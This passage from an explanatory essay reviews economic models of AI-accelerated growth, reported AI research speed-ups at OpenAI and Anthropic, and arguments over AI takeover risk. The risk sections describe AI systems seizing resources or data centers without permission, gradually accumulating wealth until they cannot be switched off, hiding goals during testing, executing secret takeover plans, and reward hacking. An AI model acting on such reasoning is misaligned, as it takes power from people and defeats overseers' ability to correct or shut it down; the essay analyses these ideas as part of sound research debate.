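where R is research effort, Q is the stock of ideas so far and q is a constant. They set λ to 1, so twice the effort produces twice as many ideas. From the work of Bloom and colleagues they take φ = −2, which means that past discoveries make new ones harder. When Q doubles, the same researchers find a quarter as many new ideas per year. Those ideas are also added to a stock twice as large, so the growth rate falls to an eighth, and keeping it up takes eight times the effort.

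If the stock of ideas is growing by 1% a year when AI suddenly multiplies research effort by 100 and holds it there, then by this formula the stock grows by 59% in the first year but only 3.5% in the tenth. It roughly triples over the ten years, which would take about 115 years at 1% a year. So a century of progress in a decade is possible even if ideas get harder to find this quickly, but almost half of it would come in the first year.

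An explosion requires research effort to keep growing. AI software might make that happen, because a program that becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. With λ at 1, this leads to an explosion only if φ is above 0. If φ is −2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the second takes two years and the third takes eight. If φ is 1/6 and the first doubling again takes six months, each later doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity in less than five years. A real program would reach some limit first, but it might improve enormously before then.

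The figure of −2 describes whole economies, and AI software may be different, as Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have argued. Estimates from fields such as computer vision and chess programs fall on both sides of the dividing line. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a chance of about 60% that fully automated AI research would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten. Progress that fast would be alarming even though it would not be instant, but these are judgements based on a model with very uncertain inputs.

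William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, argued in 2025 that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimated that the research effort AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grew by less than 5%. At those rates, an AI workforce that did 1% as much research as people would overtake them in about a year and a half. The estimate combines growth in chips, more efficient software and better training, and assumes all three will continue. It also measures the amount of thinking, and more thinking doesn't always bring proportionally more progress.

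### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti think that progress will accelerate but that the economy will take decades to show it, because total output is limited by weak links, the essential tasks that hold it back however fast other tasks become. According to Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog that discusses Jones's work, the US economy has kept growing at 2% a year since 1970 even though computing power has become 100 million times cheaper. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

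The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is below one, every task is essential. Take two equally important tasks, writing software and testing it, with an elasticity of 0.5. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the two productivities, a and b:

output = 2ab / (a + b).

If writing and testing both start with a productivity of 1, output is 1. Making writing ten times more productive raises output to 1.82, and making it 100 times more productive raises output to 1.98. If writing were infinitely productive, output would be 2, because all the remaining work would be testing.

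Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, at which infinitely productive writing would raise output by only 35%. They also consider an economy in which infinitely productive machines do half of all paid work, worth a third of GDP. GDP would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, rise by half with 0.5, and more than triple with 0.75. The elasticity therefore matters more than whether the machines are a thousand or a million times better than people.

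To estimate how automation has affected growth, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what share of them machines did in different years. In their main series, this share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, American businesses would have missed at least 87% of their productivity growth since then. They call the measurement of automation "heroic," and their results depend heavily on it. For example, they calculate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

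They then simulate a future in which automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and research improves the machines, which take over more tasks. In the first simulation, machines throughout the economy improve at their historical pace. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030, nears 10% by 2040, and keeps accelerating until the model breaks down around 2060, when income becomes infinite. Even with machines improving this fast, reaching that point takes about 40 years from the model's start in 2020, because machines must first take over the last few tasks.

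If machines could never do some tasks, growth would not explode. With 5% of the economy permanently left to people, infinite productivity everywhere else would multiply output by about 3.6. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at their own tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

These figures come from a March 2026 draft marked preliminary. Jones's slides for a talk in May give slightly higher figures, with 2.6% in place of 2.5%. Growth in the fast scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 13% by 2040.

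### Critics who expect faster automation

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way to study past automation but doubts that it captures what is new about AI. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves every machine. In reality, companies would direct research at whatever task was holding them back, because that would be most profitable. The single stock also prevents AI research from improving AI faster than everything else. Coey adds that AI may change the formula for producing ideas. For example, if AI makes it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work, φ will rise. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. But Coey doesn't quantify any of these changes, and admits that replacing a model requires a better one.

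Jones and Tonetti's simulated growth is also slower because they treat research as something bought with ordinary output, so whatever holds back the economy holds back discovery too. They suggest people may keep some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or caring for a confused dementia patient at night. These tasks matter a great deal for GDP, but a shortage of kindergarten teachers wouldn't stop an AI from designing a better chip. Technology could therefore advance much faster than the economy, which would make MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast easier to reconcile with modest GDP growth.

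The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. At that rate the economy doubles in less than three years, compared with almost six at Jones's 13%. The difference is mainly due to robots. Bayesian Investor expects them to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, while the slow scenario implies the 2040s or later. Once people are no longer the weak links, a low elasticity between human and machine tasks hardly matters, and other shortages, such as energy, would limit growth instead.

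That reasoning is sound if the robots arrive. The evidence that they will is a trend in the length of computer tasks AI can complete, which Bayesian Investor expects to extend to physical work. Jones's slides give the opposing example of self-driving cars, which completed a desert race in 2005, although people still do most of the driving more than 20 years later. But the data behind Jones and Tonetti's estimates end between 2017 and 2023, so the estimates would not reflect a recent change in the trend. Neither side has good evidence yet about general-purpose robots.

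### Intelligence saturation

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), a Brookings Institution working paper, reaches a similar conclusion by dividing the economy differently, into work that people could do remotely and work that requires physical presence. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. Because the two kinds of output complement each other, improving remote work alone raises total output for a while, but eventually further improvements stop helping. The paper calls this intelligence saturation.

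In one simulation, the amount of AI doubles every six months. Output and wages rise at first, then level off some time after AI has taken over all remote work. If the two kinds of output could instead replace each other, output and wages would keep growing without limit. The result therefore depends on the elasticity again, and Kording and Marinescu take their value from estimates for labour and capital in manufacturing. Those estimates may be a poor guide to how well intelligence can replace physical work. It can replace some things, such as a business trip that becomes a video call, but not others, such as a bridge.

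The levelling off also depends on a fixed amount of physical equipment. If AI helped people build factories and robots faster, the ceiling would rise. The model therefore describes the first few years after a jump in intelligence better than it describes the following decades.

Kording and Marinescu also cite evidence that people with higher IQs aren't proportionately more successful, and that among the highest earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as income rises. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the differences between people are small compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence, and because income depends on much besides ability.

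### Writing code and shipping it

Software is a good place to test these models because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier.

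With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, lines of code rose to about 17 times their earlier level, and developers made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (finished versions that other people can install). Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume.

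A count of releases may understate the gains, because a release with three times as many new features still counts as one. But the researchers also found that total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen across four large app marketplaces, even though there were more new apps. Many of the extra apps had almost no users. They may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. People's limited time for apps is also a weak link that no programming tool can remove.

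### AI research as the test case

The software that matters most for an intelligence explosion is AI itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent workday. Until June, its agents had run for fewer hours in total than its people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

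An agent workday measures time, not results. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs, and did very little high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record, but OpenAI also had many more chips than before. The company itself doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to keep up with these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

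Anthropic has published similar figures. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that since August Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development and taken part in more than 90%. In July, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, noted that an earlier Claude model raised the amount of code added to Anthropic's projects eightfold, but warned that such an increase is hard to translate into research productivity.

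METR then spent 11 weeks investigating progress at Anthropic directly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers, and saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

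Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If AI made half of the work 12 times as productive and left the other half unchanged, the formula for two tasks would give an overall gain of 1.85, close to 1.9. The match is probably a coincidence, since people are poor judges of their own productivity and the two figures cover different periods. But if weak links matter, we would expect to see a twelvefold gain in people's own work alongside a doubling of overall progress.

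The report is difficult to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The benchmark index is also an artificial scale, so gaining twice as many points a year doesn't necessarily mean twice as much useful progress. Reasoning models are another cause of faster progress. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models.

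In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz takes the report as a sign that AI able to improve itself without people could be less than a year away if the trend continues. He points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which is a good reason to take faster forecasts more seriously. But one doubling doesn't show that another will follow. The gains will keep growing if AI also takes over planning and choosing what to study, but they will shrink, as in the two-task example, if it gets better only at the tasks it already does.

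### Better algorithms or more chips?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and they can't get around that weak link just by thinking. But models can improve a great deal without larger training runs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses whether AI companies could pace their progress using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. Kaplan's explanation is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Most of the Claude models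 released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish attributes much of AI's recent improvement to better algorithms and not only to more computing power, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He thinks progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger.

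Chips still matter. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power, and a company may run thousands of experiments before it finds the method that reduces the computing power needed for the final training run. McCandlish himself still considers computing power an important foundation of AI research. OpenAI saw a small example of this in August, when it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. The computing power used for experiments with those models fell by 59% in a week, but experiments with other models took up about 85% of what had been freed, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

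Researchers don't yet know how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies to try to estimate how easily researchers and chips can replace each other. In one version of their analysis, the two replaced each other easily, so a huge AI workforce could keep making progress on the chips it had. In the other, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and found that the two hardly replaced each other at all, so an AI workforce would soon need more data centers to keep making progress.

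## Do arguments for AI risk assume a flawless reasoner?

Arguments that AI could destroy humanity often start from the idea that money, influence and computing power help with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals might all try to get them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. For example, an AI workforce that needed more data centers would have a reason to acquire them, even without permission.

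Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the people who criticise their AI company, Mechanize, have no standard argument that they could answer. But the best-known versions overlap a good deal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out one by Joe Carlsmith, and Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines another before looking for holes in it. Combined, they run roughly like this:

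1. People will build AI systems that are much better than humans at most mental work.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals over long periods. (This takes some coherence.)
3. Some of those goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Because power helps with almost any goal, some of these systems will try to take it from people. (This takes coherence too, since a system that keeps dropping its goals has little use for power.)
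5. They will succeed. (This takes accuracy, and speed makes it easier.)
6. People will lose control of their future for good, which will be a catastrophe.

Nothing on this list mentions logic or perfection. What matters is how much coherence, accuracy and speed the argument needs.

### Slower and less accurate AI

Grace gives two ways AI could take control. It might quickly become overwhelmingly powerful, perhaps through an intelligence explosion, or it might gradually gain money and influence because it is better at getting them than people are. The gradual route doesn't depend on fast discoveries. Suppose AI systems outside human control own 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while everyone else's grows by 5%. The systems will own half of the world's wealth after about 34 years. People would have far more time to respond than if the takeover took a week, but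 they might still fail to act. By the time they were worried enough, they might depend on the systems too much to switch them off.

The argument doesn't require an AI that never makes mistakes either. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, told the magazine Persuasion that superintelligence means AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. An AI could meet that standard and still make many mistakes, as long as it made fewer than the best human at each task.

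Mistakes do matter for a secret plan. If a plan has 20 steps and any failure exposes it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it will succeed only 36% of the time. When Lean rejects a proof, the AI can try again, but people who catch one attempt to seize power can start looking for others. So an AI that makes mistakes gives people more chances to stop it, if they take its failures seriously.

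### Would an incoherent AI be safer?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) thinks the argument for AI risk assumes "supercoherence", meaning behaviour much more coherent than that of any person or institution. In the usual story, a company tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI overthrows governments and covers the Earth with paperclip factories. Sohl-Dickstein doubts that any very intelligent system would stick to one goal like that, since people, the smartest creatures we know of, keep changing their goals and undermining their own efforts. In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, people also judged smarter things to be less coherent.

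In his view, an AI that consistently pursued the wrong goal could threaten humanity's survival, but one with no consistent goal would cause harm more like that of industrial accidents or misinformation. Incoherence would also be easier to spot, because an incoherent AI would misbehave at every stage of its development, while one with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until the difference began to matter.

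Hägele and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more random during long reasoning, think future failures may look more like industrial accidents. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still warn that an AI could consistently pursue a bad goal that its developers had trained into it by accident, so they want more research on reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Thorstad mentions an agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head.

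A simple calculation supports the comparison with accidents. Suppose an AI ignores its instructions at random in one decision out of a million. If it makes a million decisions a day, it will do so about once a day, and one of these errors may eventually hurt somebody. But a takeover needs many bad decisions that support one another, and purely random errors would almost never produce them, because the chance that ten decisions in a row all go wrong is one in 10^60.

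An AI can be inconsistent without being random, though. A government may change its policies every few years and still fight a four-year war. The experiments also can't rule out a hidden plan, because Hägele and colleagues could measure errors only on tasks with a known target. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of their work, objects that they practically assume away deceptive AI. An AI hiding its goals would try to give the right answers in tests, so we could learn little from its few errors there about what it would do later.

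Hägele and colleagues also expect incoherence for a theoretical reason, which is that a language model doesn't pursue a goal unless developers train it to, and most possible systems of that kind pursue no goal. The critique answers, with an argument it credits to Claude, that most possible systems don't write grammatical English either, but training produces systems that do. AI companies are now working hard to train systems that can finish long, difficult tasks. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that those systems will have goals beyond their tasks.

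### Consistent enough to win

Other critics replied online that an AI doesn't have to be more consistent than people to be dangerous. People are less consistent than amoebas by the standards of Sohl-Dickstein's survey, but they kill amoebas whenever they clean a sink. One commenter on the critique compares humanity to an anthill. When someone more capable than the ants lives next to it, the ants' preferences soon stop mattering. This commenter expects AI to be disastrous, despite doubting that capable minds come to serve a single grand goal, since people keep taking up new projects that have little to do with their old ones.

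A more powerful species doesn't always wipe out the weaker ones around it, and ants are still very common. But it can wipe one out without planning to. North America once had billions of passenger pigeons, which hunters shot for food or money, and the last one died in 1914. The comparison is limited because pigeons didn't design people and couldn't test, retrain or switch them off. An AI would have to be consistent enough to get past those controls, which is harder than wiping out pigeons but much easier than being perfectly coherent.

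Yudkowsky and Soares don't assume perfect coherence. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book, states that "no finite mind can be perfectly efficient". Its example is Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides they are sour. If he later won't give up even a little to get the same grapes, he has either wasted energy by jumping or missed out on something he wanted. The fox is inefficient, but he is still dangerous to rabbits.

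The supplement uses the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to argue that we can roughly divide an effective mind into its predictions and the outcomes it steers towards. Thornley's objections are a reason to doubt that the theorem shows this. But the risk argument depends only on a looser claim, that an AI good at difficult tasks will keep finding ways to reach some outcome. We can test that claim by watching what AI systems do.

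### Weak goals and limited ambitions

Grace doubts that AI will pursue goals strongly enough to be dangerous. She imagines a house-cleaning robot that runs on a huge number of rules like "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house, but it wouldn't look for new ways to get houses tidy and would have no reason to make itself more coherent. She calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents".

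Companies might prefer AI systems that are less strongly goal-directed. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. If strongly goal-directed AI tends to cause damage, customers have a reason to buy a weaker kind. Grace describes a world in which AI systems help make Walmart profitable by forecasting sales and planning strategy, but don't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because nobody designed them to do that.

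This is plausible for cleaning and perhaps for running shops, but less so for research, where customers pay for solutions that nobody foresaw. Even a system that searches hard for solutions may have limited goals, though. Grace points out that somebody who cares mainly about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game gathering money to invest in better chess. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to prove a theorem by Friday has little reason to spend years building up power, though it might use computing power without permission.

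*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) replies that earlier work already fills the gaps Grace found in the argument for AI risk, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Grace herself thinks some of the gaps can probably be filled, but notes that nobody has measured how goal-directed an AI would have to be to cause a disaster, or how strongly training and markets push AI in that direction. Neither side can settle the matter by argument without those measurements.

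Thorstad thinks the weakest step is the one from "power would be useful" to "AI will take it". Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI will disempower humanity has to show that the AI will want power very much and care very little about what happens to people. Slightly wrong goals aren't enough, because an AI that cares a bit too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but isn't a threat.

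His point also implies that more coherence makes an AI safer if it cares enough about people, because it will refuse to harm them every time rather than most of the time. More coherence makes an AI more dangerous if it cares too little. Evidence that AI is becoming more coherent is therefore alarming only when combined with evidence that its goals are bad.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. This contradicts some people's hope that a perfectly logical mind would work out what is right and do it. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book defends a similar view. Minds that predict the weather well will tend to agree, because they check their predictions against the same sky, but two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides, because logic alone doesn't determine which side to choose. *Critique of Superintelligence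 Part 1* (2018) objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in different senses. When he argues that AI could learn to hack computers and manipulate people, he means the ability to do whatever human minds can do, which includes questioning one's own goals. When he argues that the same AI might want only paperclips, he means skill at prediction and planning. The objection makes the paperclip goal less likely, but a commenter replied that some brilliant people have had terrible values, and that an AI might think deeply about ethics and decide to end all life. A better reason for hope, from Thorstad, is that language models understand a good deal of human morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it still refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. It probably learned to answer this way from human writing and further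 training, not from logic, and a good answer doesn't guarantee that it would behave well.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined asking an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. As Understanding AI recounts, the AI turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to do as much computing as possible, to gain more computing power for the problem. This AI is extremely single-minded, but it isn't a flawless reasoner. If it could see the answer at once and be certain, it would have no use for the extra computing power.

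The real proof took Levent Alpöge and Claude about six weeks and caused no disaster. That doesn't refute Bostrom, whose story is about what an AI might do to achieve a goal, not about how hard the problem is. But Yudkowsky saw the proof as a warning sign that people had named in advance. Soon after the announcement in November 2026, he called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%, but most of the work of reaching 90% is done by the time uranium reaches 15%.

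How much the proof should worry us depends on how likely an AI with mathematical skill alone was to find it. Suppose that before the proof, someone thought there was a 10% chance that today's AI was close to being dangerous, and a 90% chance that such an AI would prove the hypothesis. If they thought an AI that was good only at mathematics had a 1% chance of proving it, the proof should raise their 10% estimate to about 91%. If they thought it had a 45% chance, their estimate should rise to only about 18%.

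Understanding AI suggests that the skill needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Other results from 2026 support this. GPT-6 Astra can write very long Lean proofs but usually failed to discover and confirm the altered law of physics in the simulated room. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than it would have seemed in 2014, when few people expected AI to become so good at mathematics while remaining so much weaker at other tasks.

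However, an AI could be dangerous without being able to plan a wedding. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* lists the abilities that Bostrom thought could help an AI take control: improving AI, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, technological research and making money. Mathematical skill probably helps most with hacking and improving AI, because programs can often check the results of both. Understanding AI notes that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical work of making models more capable, so the same skill might speed up AI progress.
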